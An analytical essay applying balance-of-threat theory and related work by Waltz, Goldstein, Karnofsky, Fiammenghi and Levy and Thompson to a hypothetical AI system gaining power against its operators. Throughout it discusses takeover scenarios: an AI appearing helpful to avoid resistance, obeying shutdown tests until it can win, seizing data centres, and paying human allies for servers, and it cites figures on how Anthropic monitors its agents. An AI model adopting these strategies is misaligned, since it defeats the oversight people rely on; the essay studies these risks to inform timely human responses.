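# Balance-of-threat theory applied to a rising AI system

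## What balance-of-threat theory says and why it is applied to AI

Balance-of-threat theory holds that states ally mainly against the power that looks most dangerous to them, which need not be the strongest one. The American political scientist Stephen Walt introduced the theory in an article, *Alliance Formation and the Balance of World Power* (1985), and expanded it in a book, *The Origins of Alliances* (1987).

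Walt wrote during the Cold War about when threatened governments join forces and when they fail to. His theory bears on artificial intelligence because some people fear that an AI system might gain power of its own, and that the governments and companies able to check it would not join forces while they still could.

### From power to threat

Walt set out to amend balance-of-power theory, which starts from the fact that no authority stands above states to protect them, so each has to look after its own survival. A state that grows much stronger than the rest could turn on any of them, so the others have reason to join the weaker side. Kenneth Waltz gave this theory its best-known modern form in his 1979 book *Theory of International Politics*, and he still held to it two decades later. In *Structural Realism after the Cold War*, Waltz (2000) wrote that unbalanced power is a potential danger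 to others "whoever wields it". He argued that even if a powerful state behaves with restraint, weaker states will worry about what it might do later. His examples are the coalitions that formed against Charles V, Louis XIV, Napoleon, Wilhelm II and Hitler.

Balancing means acting to check a threatening power. A state can balance internally, by building up its own strength, or externally, by joining with other states. States often do both, and a state that doubts its allies will rely more on internal balancing.

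Walt kept much of this. His 1985 article gives two reasons for balancing that Waltz could have accepted unchanged. The first is survival. States put themselves at risk "if they fail to curb a potential hegemon before it becomes too strong", and siding with the dominant power means "placing one's trust in its continued benevolence". The second is influence. A state that joins the weaker side has more influence there because that side needs its help.

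Walt argued in the book that states "ally to balance against threats rather than against power alone". Power still matters a great deal in his theory, but it is one of four things that make a state look dangerous. Aggregate power is a state's total resources, meaning its population, industry, armed forces and technology. Geographic proximity matters because a nearby power can do harm more easily than an equal one across an ocean. Offensive capability is the ability to threaten another state's sovereignty or survival without unacceptable losses. It can differ widely between two equally rich states if one has spent its money on fortifications and the other on tank divisions. Perceived intentions are what others believe a power wants to do, whether or not they are right.

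Because the theory counts a state's intentions as part of the threat it poses, a state's own conduct can lead others to ally against it. Walt's book opens with leaders who overlooked this. In the decades before the First World War, Germany's leaders ignored the possibility that France would ally with Russia or that Britain would come to terms with Russia, and German behaviour then helped produce both alignments. Japan's leaders expected their pact with Nazi Germany and Fascist Italy to deter the United States, but it hardened American resistance and moved Washington closer to Britain and the Soviet Union.

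### Siding with the threat

The alternative to balancing is bandwagoning, which means siding with the threatening power, for safety or for gain. Walt asked whether aggression gets easier with each conquest or provokes resistance that grows faster than the conquests do. The answer depends on which response is more common among states. Anyone trying to dominate them will tend to fail if most states balance, but will find each success leading to the next if most bandwagon.

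American governments in the Cold War tended to expect other states to bandwagon. The National Security Council warned in 1953 that allies who doubted American resolve would be tempted by neutralism. Dean Rusk, as secretary of state, defended the war in Vietnam by arguing that the structure of peace would collapse if America's pledge became worthless. Randall Schweller's *Bandwagoning for Profit* (1994) describes the worldview behind these fears as a machine of wheels within wheels, in which a small local disturbance spreads through the whole. In the balancing view, the world consists of many separate regions that each correct themselves, so a prudent power can safely stay out of most of them.

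Walt thought the fears were exaggerated. He studied alliances in the Middle East and concluded that balancing is far more common than bandwagoning. He expected a state to be more likely to bandwagon if it is weak, and so would add little to a coalition and suffer badly for joining one, if it has no available allies, or if the threat seems appeasable and a bargain with it likely to hold. Reading notes on the book's second chapter (2010) list the opposite conditions as favouring balancing, namely strength, a good chance of allied support and an unalterably aggressive opponent. The notes also include a wartime exception, in which states drift towards the likely winner once they can see who it will be.

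All of these conditions concern states that bandwagon out of fear. Schweller's title points to a different motive. A state may side with a rising power because it expects a share of the gains, even if it doesn't feel threatened. Counting how often frightened states give in will miss these cases.

### The American cases

The Cold War gave Walt his clearest example of a stronger state seeming less threatening than a weaker one. By most measures the United States was the stronger superpower, and Walt (2002), in *American Primacy*, judged it stronger for most, if not all, of the period. Soviet forces matched American ones only in Europe, and the Soviet Union never had a comparable ability to send ships, aircraft and troops around the world. If states simply joined the weaker side, Western Europe and Japan should have aligned with the Soviet Union. They allied with the United States instead, and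 by 1987 the American alliance was considerably more powerful than the Soviet one.

The other three factors explain this. Soviet divisions equipped to attack were stationed near West Germany's border, and the West German government thought Soviet leaders' aims were worse than American leaders'. The United States, the stronger power, was an ocean away and was offering protection.

Waltz's partial answer was that allies hardly affect the central balance in a world of two superpowers. France left NATO's command structure and China left the Soviet bloc, and neither departure tilted the balance. If he was right, the superpowers balanced each other mostly through their own efforts, so counting who sided with whom shows little about whether power was in balance. This is a fair defence of his theory, but it leaves out the smaller states' choices, which Walt wanted to explain. When Waltz himself explained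 why NATO had lasted as a military alliance, he pointed to the direct threat its members saw in the Soviet Union.

The years after 1991 are harder to explain on the balance-of-power view. The Soviet Union was gone, and no other state came close to the United States in power. By Walt's figures for 2002, the United States produced about a quarter of the world's goods and services and spent more on defence than the next nine countries combined, seven of which were its close allies. On the balance-of-power view, other states should have formed a coalition against it, but they did not. France, Russia and China worked to undercut American policy on Iraq and Serbia, Russia and China signed a friendship treaty, and other countries voted the United States off a United Nations human rights body. Walt called these efforts surprisingly modest given American power.

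Walt's explanation was that the United States lies far from the other centres of power and was not trying to dominate any of them, so the major states of Europe and Asia worried more about their neighbours. A rival explanation is based on the difference between sea powers and land powers. Two years earlier, in *Keeping the World "Off-Balance"*, Walt (2000) had also drawn on the theory of collective goods. A coalition that restrains a dominant state protects everybody, including states that contributed nothing, so each state is tempted to wait for the others to act. Balancing can therefore fail even when everyone sees the threat, so the absence of a coalition is only weak evidence that nobody was afraid.

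Waltz dismissed the idea that other states found the United States too nice to fear. He wrote that earlier great wars had left several great powers standing, which could quickly build a new balance, while the Cold War left only one. He still expected a new balance, probably from the growth of China and Japan, but admitted that the timing could not be predicted from theory. The admission is honest, but it seriously weakens his argument, because a forecast without a date is very hard to prove wrong. Walt's explanation is also weak in one respect, because it is easy to decide after the fact that a state must have looked harmless since nobody balanced against it. Any fair test of the theory has to guard against that.

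The two theories disagree less than their names suggest. Walt accepts that in a world of independent states the most powerful one "will always appear at least somewhat threatening". In his view, restraint and shared goals weaken the tendency to balance against it but never eliminate it. He therefore advised Washington to use force sparingly, to act with at least one other major power where possible, and to keep repeating reassuring gestures. These are ways for the strongest party in a system to put off a coalition against itself.

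### A rising AI system

A rising AI system is an AI system, or many copies acting together, that is gaining power it can use for goals its operators did not choose. This definition excludes obedient AI that strengthens a government, because Walt's theory already covers that government without adjustment. The unfamiliar case is an AI system whose power no one else controls in practice.

A government could balance against such a system internally, by hardening its own networks and keeping the means to shut the system down, or externally, by joining other governments and companies in setting and enforcing limits on it. Bandwagoning would mean giving the system more access and authority in exchange for protection or profit. The profit motive Schweller describes seems especially relevant, because a company that earns money from a system has a reason other than fear to side with it.

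Timing matters more in balancing against an AI system than it did among states. Writers on AI risk use the term decisive strategic advantage for a lead large enough for its holder to dominate everyone else combined. Balancing works by pooling strength, so it fails once one party has such a lead, even if everyone else joins the coalition. The grand coalitions that Waltz lists, two against Napoleon and one in each world war, formed after terrible losses and still won because their members were together stronger than the enemy. A coalition against a rising AI system could form too late to recover. Walt's 1985 remark about curbing a potential hegemon before it becomes too strong was prudent advice for dealing with states, but with an AI system that early period could be the only one in which balancing is possible.

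From here one can build an argument that no coalition would form in time:

1. States combine against threats, not against power as such.
2. How threatening a power looks depends on its aggregate power, its proximity, its offensive capability and its perceived intentions.
3. A diffuse, helpful-seeming AI without territory scores low on most of these.
4. So a coalition against it would form late or not at all.

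The post-1991 case makes this plausible. The United States was very strong, but it was far away and seemed to want nothing from its peers, and it met little organised resistance for at least a decade. An AI system trying to avoid resistance could follow the advice Walt gave to Washington, and a system that is merely useful to many people might avoid resistance without planning to. The comparison is limited because other governments had figures on American strength when they made their choices, and perhaps nobody has comparable figures for an AI system.

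Waltz would reject the opening premise, because he holds that states balance against power itself. On his view, even a friendly and helpful AI system would eventually bring others together against it. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because his theory doesn't predict when they would unite, and the worry is that they would do so too late. Governments might also act too late for a reason the argument leaves out. They could recognise the danger and still wait for one another to take on the burden of acting, as the theory of collective goods would suggest.

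The argument depends most on the claim that such an AI would score low, which Walt does not make. The claim is an inference from his theory to something he was not writing about, and the four factors may not carry over unchanged. For example, Walt measured distance in miles, and it is not obvious whether software running inside a country's own companies should count as remote or very near. The description of the AI also covers the factors unevenly. "Diffuse" suggests that its aggregate power might be hard to add up, "without territory" means that it has no border for neighbours to watch, and "helpful-seeming" concerns its intentions. None of these terms is a reason to expect its offensive capability to be low.

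## Aggregate power: what an AI's strength consists of and whose it is

It is much less clear what belongs to an AI system than what belongs to a state. Walt could add up a state's aggregate power because there was little doubt about which resources to count. West Germany's people, factories and army divisions were inside one border and under one government, and an observer could expect most of them to still be there ten years later.

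An AI model is a large file of numbers. A company can load the file onto thousands of machines and run each copy separately, so "the system" might mean the file, one running copy, or all the copies together. The machines may belong to a cloud provider and the file to the developer, while the instructions come from a customer in another country. Models are also short-lived. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, finished training three unreleased models between July and October alone, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). A government that wanted to balance against "Claude" would first have to decide whether it was facing one rising power or a quick succession of them.

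Walt's theory can probably still apply to an AI that runs as many copies, because it depends on how observers see a power. Governments would have some reason to see the copies of one model as a single party. The copies all run from the same file, so a harmful tendency in one is likely to be present in the rest, whereas an army's soldiers can have different loyalties.

A harder problem is whose power an observer should count. Much of the power connected with an AI system belongs to the people who use it. If a bank lets a model trade for it, the profits and the influence over markets are the bank's. A system might also be able to seize power it doesn't yet hold, for instance by breaking into badly secured servers. And it may already direct some power, meaning that it decides what certain resources do and no person can reliably overrule it. Only this last kind of power is the system's own in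 the way that an army is a government's.

States also have untapped power, which scholars call latent power. A government with a large population and few soldiers, for example, can raise an army later. But that government already rules the people it would conscript, whereas the resources an AI system might seize belong to somebody else. The same data centre can count towards America's strength, a company's strength, and the strength a rogue model might one day have.

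### AI and humanity as two parties

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein treats AI systems as one side and humanity as the other, and applies the political scientist James Fearon's bargaining model of war. In the model, two parties, A and B, dispute resources worth 1. If they fight, the war destroys a share *d* of the resources and the winner takes the rest. A wins with probability *p*, so fighting is worth *p*(1 − *d*) to A and (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*) to B.

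Suppose each side has an even chance of winning and war would destroy a fifth of the pot. Fighting is then worth 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 to each of them. If A's present share (Goldstein's *q*) is below 0.4, A would rather fight than keep it. But the two sides' war values add up to only 0.8, so some new division would give both of them more than fighting would.

That changes if they disagree about *p*. Goldstein thinks many humans will be certain of winning, because they don't believe AI systems could ever be more than obedient tools. In the same example, such people would value war at 0.8, and an AI system that gave itself a 30% chance of winning would value it at 0.24. Together the two sides would demand 1.04, which is more than the whole pot, so no bargain could satisfy both.

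Estimating *p* is largely a matter of estimating relative strength, and Goldstein gives several reasons why people would find this hard to do for AI. They cannot convert a score on a multiple-choice test into a chance of victory. They have no earlier war between humans and AI to learn from. Models also behave unpredictably in conditions that differ from those in which developers tested them.

Goldstein's model makes strong assumptions. It considers only AI systems that have goals in conflict with humanity's, reason strategically, and have roughly human-level power. Without conflicting goals there is nothing to bargain over. A system that doesn't reason strategically is a hazard, like a faulty reactor, and people can deal with it without negotiating. A system much weaker than humanity would pose little risk, and one much stronger would have no need to bargain, a position Goldstein compares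 to that of people stepping on ant-hills. Balancing also stops working once one side has such a decisive strategic advantage.

Goldstein's argument also requires AI systems to act together, though he thinks they could do so without a state. They might be a swarm of identical copies, a very large AI-run corporation, or loosely coordinated systems fighting something like a guerrilla war inside a country. He argues that these differences matter less than the structure of the conflict. That may be true of bargaining, but it seems wrong for alliances, because governments forming a coalition need to agree on whom it is against. They could fairly easily name copies of a single model as the target, but not thousands of different systems inside different companies' products, even if those systems together did as much damage. Goldstein suggests keeping AI designs varied so that the systems find it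 harder to coordinate. That would probably make them weaker, but if they coordinated anyway, the variety could also make it harder for governments to recognise them as one party.

Goldstein's model has a larger gap on the human side because it treats humanity as a single party that has already joined forces, while Walt asked when separate parties would do so. Goldstein's discussion of power shifts comes closer to Walt's question. If AI systems keep getting stronger, humans can't trust a bargain made today, because the AI side could demand better terms later. This gives humans a motive to attack early. Goldstein cites the political scientist Jack Levy, who argues that a rapid shift makes a military response more likely because the declining side has less time to build up its strength or find allies. Fast AI progress might therefore lead one frightened government to strike alone before a coalition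 could form.

### How many copies could the hardware run?

Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the foundation Open Philanthropy, argued in 2022 that AI systems could defeat all of humanity because they could outnumber and out-earn humans, even if no single system was more capable than a skilled person. He assumed that the systems would coordinate and set aside why they would want to defeat humanity.

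He took his inputs from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra on how much computing it would take to create a transformative AI model. Karnofsky supposed that around 2036 somebody trains a model that can do anything a person could do while working remotely from a computer. Training it takes 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, and running one copy takes 10¹⁴ operations per second. The hardware that did the training could then supply this much work:

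10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 317 million years.

That amounts to more than 300 million copies working at once for a year. Karnofsky compared this number with the American armed forces and the world's working-age population. The copies would outnumber active and reserve American military personnel by more than a hundred to one, and would equal about 6% of the world's working-age population. He expected their number to grow because the copies could earn money, rent more hardware, and find ways to run more copies on the hardware they had.

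The number of copies depends only on the ratio of training compute to running compute, which is very uncertain. Karnofsky assumes that running a copy takes a tenth of the compute in Cotra's central estimate. With her estimate and the same training compute, the hardware would support about 32 million copies. Karnofsky pointed out that using her central estimates for both would give more copies than his own figure, because her estimate of training compute is also higher.

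The calculation also assumes that somebody can afford to run the hardware for another year. A developer that rented its hardware and spent all its money on training could not. Karnofsky answered that investors who had paid for a speculative project would probably pay at least as much again once it had worked. That seems reasonable for a model that can do almost any remote job.

By 2026, some of the inputs Karnofsky assumes look closer than others. The largest training runs are still well below his 10³⁰ operations, though developers seldom publish their size. The compute for a run a thousand times smaller than his would be enough to run about 317,000 copies for a year, if each copy used as much compute as he assumes. The models also fall short of his description, since even at Anthropic people still supervise the work.

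The least realistic assumption may be that the hardware would be available. In a May 2026 analysis included in *Our latest work*, the research institute Epoch AI found that demand for AI output appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce it. Copies working for themselves would have to displace paying customers, who would notice. But Epoch AI also found that the companies developing the most advanced models don't yet use most of the world's AI computing power. This supports another part of Karnofsky's argument, that keeping the number of AI systems low would not make people safe, because one escaped system could rent or break into servers, copy itself, earn money and rent more. If most of the suitable hardware is outside the leading laboratories, we can infer little about how many copies there could be from the number running today.

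People could try to switch the machines off. Karnofsky thought a large population of AI systems would find ways around this, for example by paying human allies to rent property and servers in the allies' names, though he admitted that the details were speculative. The copies would also need to have the same goals, which he thought reasonably likely if developers had trained them in similar ways. Even then, two systems that each pursued a goal single-mindedly might come into conflict over a small difference between their goals.

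Karnofsky's 300 million is therefore an estimate of what AI systems could direct after they had won control of the hardware. It is not evidence that they could win control, and a coalition might still stop them while they are trying.

### What there is to count in 2026

An observer might assess an AI's aggregate power using rough equivalents of Walt's components. The number of copies running is the closest equivalent of population. Computing power and money stand in for industry, and research done by AI stands in for technology.

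According to an Anthropic figure reported in Anjaly Raj's *AI is now building AI* (2026), about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at any one time in August on the company's most-used internal platform. An agent is a copy of a model that works through a many-step task without waiting for instructions at each step. The figure excludes copies that serve customers, and there seems to be no public total for the industry.

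Anthropic controls these agents mostly through other software. An automatic monitor checks each action before the agent takes it. In August the monitor blocked about one decision in 47,000, or more than 20,000 out of over a billion. A second system reviews the agents' activity afterwards and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week. People look at about 50 of these, or roughly one in 2,000. This may be enough to catch the worst cases, but that depends on the software selecting those cases for human review.

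Control is spread much more widely outside the company. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (2026) reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, produces 2.6 million changes a week to public projects on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. That is 4.5% of all such changes. The programmers who use the tool decide what to ask for and what to keep.

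Companies also decide how to use computing power. During a sample week in July, about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research went to safety work, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* (2026). The share was about 12% for research that AI itself carried out.

Money is the component with the least evidence. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) described Anthropic as preparing for what could be the largest stock market listing ever, but the proceeds would belong to the company and its investors. No reliable public figure seems to exist for money that AI systems direct themselves. Such a figure would be more useful for Walt's purposes than a company's revenue, because a system with its own money could pay for servers its developer didn't know about.

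Anthropic rates its own research tasks by how automated they are. In August 2026, Claude was "leading" 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. Leading means that the model completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. In more than 90% of the work, Claude either led or did large parts of the task under close direction, but it did none of the work fully autonomously.

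Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported that an outside investigation by METR found Anthropic's models improving at about twice their earlier pace on well-defined tasks, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI, but said this number was very uncertain too. In informal polls, Anthropic staff guessed that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because employees had put little effort into their answers and a speed-up for one person is not the same as a speed-up for the company.

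Most of these numbers measure power that people exert through AI. The 2026 hacking incidents, in which autonomous agents broke into outside systems, come closest to an exception. On this evidence, any AI system directs almost no aggregate power for itself, while the power people exert through AI systems is large and growing quickly.

Control over a developer's resources could shift from people to its AI system without anyone deciding that it should. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) describes a company handing a growing share of AI development to AI systems. As The Next Web noted, Claude now writes code faster than Anthropic's staff can review it, so human review has become the bottleneck. A company in that position has a strong commercial reason to review less. If it does, people will still own the resources, but the AI system will make more of the decisions about them.

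Outsiders would find this hard to follow. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that public information about automated AI research depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases from companies. Even METR could not show most of the evidence it considered most useful, because Anthropic had the right to censor confidential material and removed it on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. The companies also keep their strongest models to themselves for a time. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out that someone who looked only at public models could argue that the general rate of progress had not changed, and that the acceleration becomes clear only when unreleased models are included. A foreign government that judged Anthropic's strength by its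 public releases would have been assessing an earlier and weaker set of models.

### Fiammenghi's security curve

Even with good figures, an observer would need to know how much power provokes a coalition. Waltz's theory implies that resistance grows as a state gets stronger. The political scientist Davide Fiammenghi argues in *The Security Curve and the Structure of International Politics* (2011) that this is true only in the middle of a state's rise. He plots a state's security, meaning its probability of survival, against its share of all states' capabilities.

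A weak state's security at first rises with its strength, because it becomes a more useful ally and its enemies don't consider it dangerous enough to be worth uniting against. Eventually its allies have enough protection and begin to worry more about its control over them than about the enemy. Some leave the alliance, neutral states side against the rising power, and its security falls even though its strength is still growing. If it gets through this period, it becomes too strong for any coalition to defeat. The other states must then side with it, and its security rises again.

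Fiammenghi estimates that balancing starts when a state holds about a third of all military capabilities, a preliminary figure drawn from Jack Levy and William Thompson's study of Europe's great land powers. Fiammenghi puts the point at which resistance becomes hopeless at about 45%, rather than half, because coalitions lose some of their strength to the difficulty of working together. Neither number should be applied to AI with confidence. They don't even cover all states, since Levy and Thompson found that naval powers provoke less balancing, and Fiammenghi left out the data on them.

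Fiammenghi uses the curve to explain differently from Walt why no coalition formed against the United States after 1991. He thinks the United States had already passed the point where balancing could work. The Soviet collapse opened the gap so suddenly that other states never had a chance to act. If he is right, the American case is weaker evidence that a harmless-looking power can escape a coalition, but it would show that a power can get past the dangerous middle of the curve by reaching the far end quickly.

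An AI system might gain a large share of power without passing through the range that provokes others to balance against it. Measured by the power it directs, it would start out very weak, and others would welcome its growth because they want a stronger partner. A state has to build its own factories and armies, usually over decades and in view of its rivals, but an AI system's owners build the machines it runs on. If the system then took control of those machines, its share of power could jump from below that range to above it.

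How worrying this is depends on how much the system could seize. Reaching 45% of the world's military capabilities is an extremely demanding standard, and data centres are not themselves military forces. A system that seized only a few large data centres would face governments that still had nearly all the world's weapons and most of its electricity. It would have exposed itself while its opponents could still win. The jump would succeed only if computing power converted quickly into other kinds of power. Karnofsky assumed that it would, but nobody has demonstrated this.

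Fiammenghi also describes how a rising state can reduce resistance to its rise. It can hide its ambitions, appeal to others with an ideology, or give them benefits, as the United States did when it paid for European recovery after 1945. He doubts that benefits work for long. They use up resources the state needs to keep rising, and rivals should foresee that the benefits will stop once the state no longer needs their goodwill.

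The most obvious benefit an AI system could provide is useful work, which would not drain the system in the same way. Customers pay for the work, and developers spend part of the money on more hardware, so the work would add to the resources the system might later take. The other difficulty would remain, because users who foresaw that the help would end ought to turn against the system early. But they would have to see its share of power approaching the point of no return, and the available figures don't show that.

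More encouragingly, Fiammenghi objects to counting how many states balance, because a few strong opponents can matter more than many weak ones. Many states sided with Napoleon, and Austria and Russia each fought him almost alone at times, but the great powers' resistance still endangered France. By the same reasoning, a few countries and companies that controlled the chips, data centres and electricity might be enough to balance against a rising AI, even without most governments, as long as the system still depended on those resources.

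### One data centre in two cases

A data centre could run 100,000 copies of a model that do whatever the owner's customers ask. The same copies could also do the same work while the system has aims of its own and waits until it can act on them safely. An observer counting resources would record the same chips, electricity, revenue and research in both cases. Karnofsky described something close to the second case, in which AI systems appear to be working hard for a company while they use its servers for their own purposes.

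Control of an army can also change while its strength stays almost the same. Foreign governments would have counted almost as many Chilean tanks the day after the coup of September 1973 as the day before, although different people now commanded them. Everyone learned of that change at once because the generals announced it, but an AI system might have good reason not to announce a similar one.

Besides counting, an inspector with access to the building could order a shutdown and see whether it worked, or compare the company's records with what the machines were doing. Such tests would be useful because they would show whether the owner still had control that day. But they would not reliably separate the two cases, because a patient system would obey the shutdown order as long as it expected to lose a fight over it.

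Walt's theory should produce these equal totals, because it treats aggregate power and perceived intentions as separate factors, and two parties with the same resources should score the same on aggregate power. But with states, an observer knows who owns the resources before asking what the owner wants. In the data centre, there is a second party only if the system has aims of its own, so an observer has to make some judgement about intentions before deciding whose power to count.

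Governments that see AI only as a tool will count data centres as part of their own strength or a rival's. Their natural response to a rival's data centres is to build more themselves. This is internal balancing, and it makes sense against another state. But if AI systems turned out to have aims of their own, the new data centres would also have increased the resources they could seize.

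## Proximity: what nearness means for something without territory

A model running in a data centre in Virginia can answer a patient in Nairobi and write code for a bank in Frankfurt in the same second. A government can work out how far away the data centre is, but neither the patient nor the bank can learn much from that distance about what the model could do to them. Whether an AI system is near or far in Walt's sense depends on why he thought distance mattered.

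### Why neighbours alarm each other

Walt argued that states worry most about nearby powers because the ability to project power declines with distance. *Grand strategy* (2024), a primer from the American think tank Defense Priorities, still gives the same reason. The economist Kenneth Boulding had worked out the idea in his 1962 book *Conflict and Defense*, where he called it the loss-of-strength gradient. Pickering (2012), in *Proximity, maps and conflict*, quotes Boulding's summary, "the further, the weaker".

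Suppose state A has a strength of 100 at home and state B has 60. They are 1,000 kilometres apart, and each loses 5 points for every 100 kilometres its forces travel. A's army arrives at B's capital with 50 points left, so B can hold out there. The two are equally strong, with 55 points each, 900 kilometres from A and 100 from B. If better transport halves A's losses, its army reaches B's capital with 75 points and can win anywhere. In Boulding's terms, B is then no longer "unconditionally viable". These numbers are invented, and real ones would be hard to find. Boulding at first believed somebody could construct a measure of strength, but by 1989 he had decided this was virtually impossible.

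When a state has a base abroad, its power declines with distance from that base rather than from its capital. According to Military Strategy Magazine, Boulding thought it made far more sense for the United States to station forces in Europe than to add to its total forces, including nuclear missiles.

Walt's 1985 article gives an example of how proximity affects threat perception. Before the First World War, Germans complained that Britain objected to their new navy but ignored other countries' shipbuilding. The British Foreign Office replied that if the press paid more attention to Germany's fleet than to Brazil's, this was because the German coast was near and Brazil was remote.

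But a close threat doesn't always produce balancing. Walt also noted that a small state on a great power's border may feel so exposed that it sides with its neighbour, as Finland did after losing two wars to the Soviet Union.

Pickering finds three comparisons running through the research on distance and war. Boxers can't fight unless they can reach each other. Next-door neighbours quarrel more than people who live several houses apart. A boil on your own neck worries you more than a famine in China. The boxers illustrate the ability to do harm, the neighbours how often two parties have dealings, and the boil what holds people's attention. For states, these usually go together. An army on the border can strike quickly, causes frequent disputes, and is on everyone's mind. Walt could therefore use distance in miles for all three, but with AI, one can be present without the others.

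Even for states, distance depends on where one measures from. Washington and Mexico City are about 3,000 kilometres apart, so measuring between capitals would make the war of 1846 a long-distance war, although the two countries share a long land border. If one counts French Guiana as part of France, then France borders Brazil. Pickering therefore calculated ten kinds of distance between states for the years 1946 to 2010, including some that differ by direction. The distance from Tehran to Iraq's border, for example, differs from the distance from Baghdad to Iran's. He then tested the measures against records of war up to 2001. War is rare in these data, with 294 cases among 553,274 yearly pairings of states, or about one in 1,900. He concluded that distance remains an important variable and that each of the ten measures can be statistically significant, depending on what a researcher wants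 to explain.

Boulding came to think that distance was becoming less important, because aircraft had made it cheaper to move armed forces and missiles could hit targets much further away. Critics have replied that a state's rivals improve their weapons too, so no great power can count on always being able to project force cheaply. The dispute continues. *Power, Parity, and Place* (2025) criticizes scholars of conflict for overlooking the gradient when they compare two states' power. Both sides accept that the cost of bringing force to bear is what matters, and that distance matters only to the extent that it raises that cost.

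### Five centuries of alliances with sea powers

The closest historical parallel to a power that wants nobody's land is a leading sea power. In *Balancing on Land and at Sea*, Levy and Thompson (2010) examined how great powers treated such states over the last five centuries. They compared Europe, where the danger came from large armies, with the global maritime system, where the leader's strength lay in its navy and trade. For the maritime system, they measured how often great powers formed coalitions against the leader, how often they allied with it, and how large those coalitions and alliances were. They then used regression analysis to see how both changed as power became more concentrated.

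Levy and Thompson found that as power became more concentrated, coalitions against the leading sea power became fewer and smaller, the opposite of what balance-of-power theory implies. Great powers also allied with the leading sea power more often than against it, and in larger numbers. In Europe, by contrast, coalitions against a would-be dominant power were frequent. In *Land Powers, Sea Powers, and the Evolution of Balancing*, Levy and Thompson (2007) summarise their earlier work as showing that great powers balanced systematically against land powers approaching hegemony, but not against leading land powers that were weaker.

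The blog post *Do States Ally Against the Leading Global Power?* (2010) reproduces their explanation in an extract from the 2010 article. They write that states care most about their territory and their constitutional order. The greatest danger to both is a large army that can cross a frontier, occupy land, remove leaders and impose a new political system. Sea powers have smaller armies and less reason to invade, because they build navies mainly to protect and expand trade. Other countries may resent the terms of that trade, but much less than they fear invasion. The extract quotes the British writer Norman Angell, who argued in 1915 that the world feared German militarism more than British "marinism" because marinism "does not encroach on social and political freedom".

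The extract also explains why great powers would go further and join the leading sea power. The sea power can help them against a threatening land power or an old rival, and it runs a trading system from which they profit. If a war is coming, they may also want a share of the spoils from the side they expect to win. The historian Sarah Paine makes the related argument in *By Land or by Sea* (2025) that the advantage moved to maritime powers once states could gain more power from industry and commerce than from wars that destroyed wealth.

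Levy and Thompson presented their findings as a limit on balance-of-power theory, which they think applies to Europe and perhaps a few other continents. The findings fit Walt's theory much better, and they offer another reason why no coalition formed against the United States after 1991. But the five centuries contain very few leading sea powers. The extract lists the Netherlands in the seventeenth century, Britain in the eighteenth and nineteenth, and the United States today. Other things these powers had in common could therefore account for much of the pattern.

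Cost is one of them. *Sea Power* uses a formal model, tested on more than two dozen navies of the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, to explain why naval strength is more concentrated than strength on land. Warships require a very large investment before they are useful, so few states can compete. If that is right, some states may not have challenged the leading sea power because they couldn't afford the fleet, whatever they thought of its intentions.

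### Blagden's objections

Geography is another. In 2011 David Blagden debated the findings with Levy and Thompson in the journal that had published them. The University of Oxford's *David Blagden publishes debate on alliance theory and sea power* summarises his main point: many of the differences between land and sea powers come as much from the sea powers' insularity as from their navies. Britain is an island, and the United States is an ocean away from its peers. Even with large armies, both would have looked less threatening to the states of continental Europe, because those armies would have had to cross water first.

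The Netherlands helps to separate the two explanations, because it led at sea but had land borders. In 1672 France, England and two German bishoprics attacked it together. That favours Blagden, since the one leading sea power without a wide water barrier faced a coalition of neighbours. But England was its main rival at sea, and Levy and Thompson expect sea powers to threaten each other more than they threaten land powers. Within two years Spain and the Holy Roman Emperor were fighting alongside the Dutch against France, the dominant army on the continent. This single case therefore gives some support to both explanations.

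Blagden also objected that Levy and Thompson left out internal balancing. This seems a serious omission, because a count of alliances misses a state that responds to a leading fleet by building its own, as Germany did in the years before 1914. The model in *Sea Power* predicts periodic bursts of this kind of naval competition, so a lack of coalitions against a sea power doesn't show that other states were content with it.

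His remaining objection was that some navies can project power ashore. Britain and France landed an army in the Crimea in 1854 to fight Russia, and modern aircraft carriers can strike far inland. Levy and Thompson acknowledge that leading sea powers have also become leading air and space powers. Their argument partly answers the objection, because it depends less on the difference between ships and soldiers than on the difference between ruling land and dominating markets. A state able to land an army may not want to keep the land. But then their explanation relies on intentions, and it would fail for a power with the same reach and worse aims.

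Which of these explanations is right matters a great deal for an AI system. If sea powers escaped coalitions because they wanted trade and not land, an AI that had no use for land might escape them too. If they escaped because water kept them at a distance, the precedent is much weaker evidence that an AI would, since no such distance separates it from the people who use it.

### An AI system as a sea power

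An AI system appears to resemble a sea power closely. It has no border to expand and no army to send across anyone else's. It offers a service that makes its users richer, and the most capable systems, like navies, require a huge investment that few can make.

Each of the reasons that Levy and Thompson give for joining a sea power has an equivalent for an AI system. A company may want the profits. A government may give an AI system access to its defence networks because it fears a rival state more than it fears the software, just as continental states took British money and ships because they feared France. Anyone who expects AI to decide future conflicts has a reason to be on good terms with it early. On this reading, an AI system would attract partners as it grew stronger, the reverse of what Waltz would predict.

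The comparison has weak points. Levy and Thompson wrote about threats to great powers, and they say only that sea powers generally left the territory of other leading powers alone. People elsewhere had a very different experience. The English East India Company arrived in Mughal India in the early seventeenth century to trade, and ran its posts with the emperor's permission. In 1757 it defeated the ruler of Bengal with the help of one of his own commanders. Three Indian rulers, including the Mughal emperor, did not form a coalition against the company until 1764, and they lost. The following year the company took over the collection of Bengal's taxes. It had gained its position by being useful to local rulers and taking sides in their quarrels, and by the time they combined against it, it was already inside the country and too strong.

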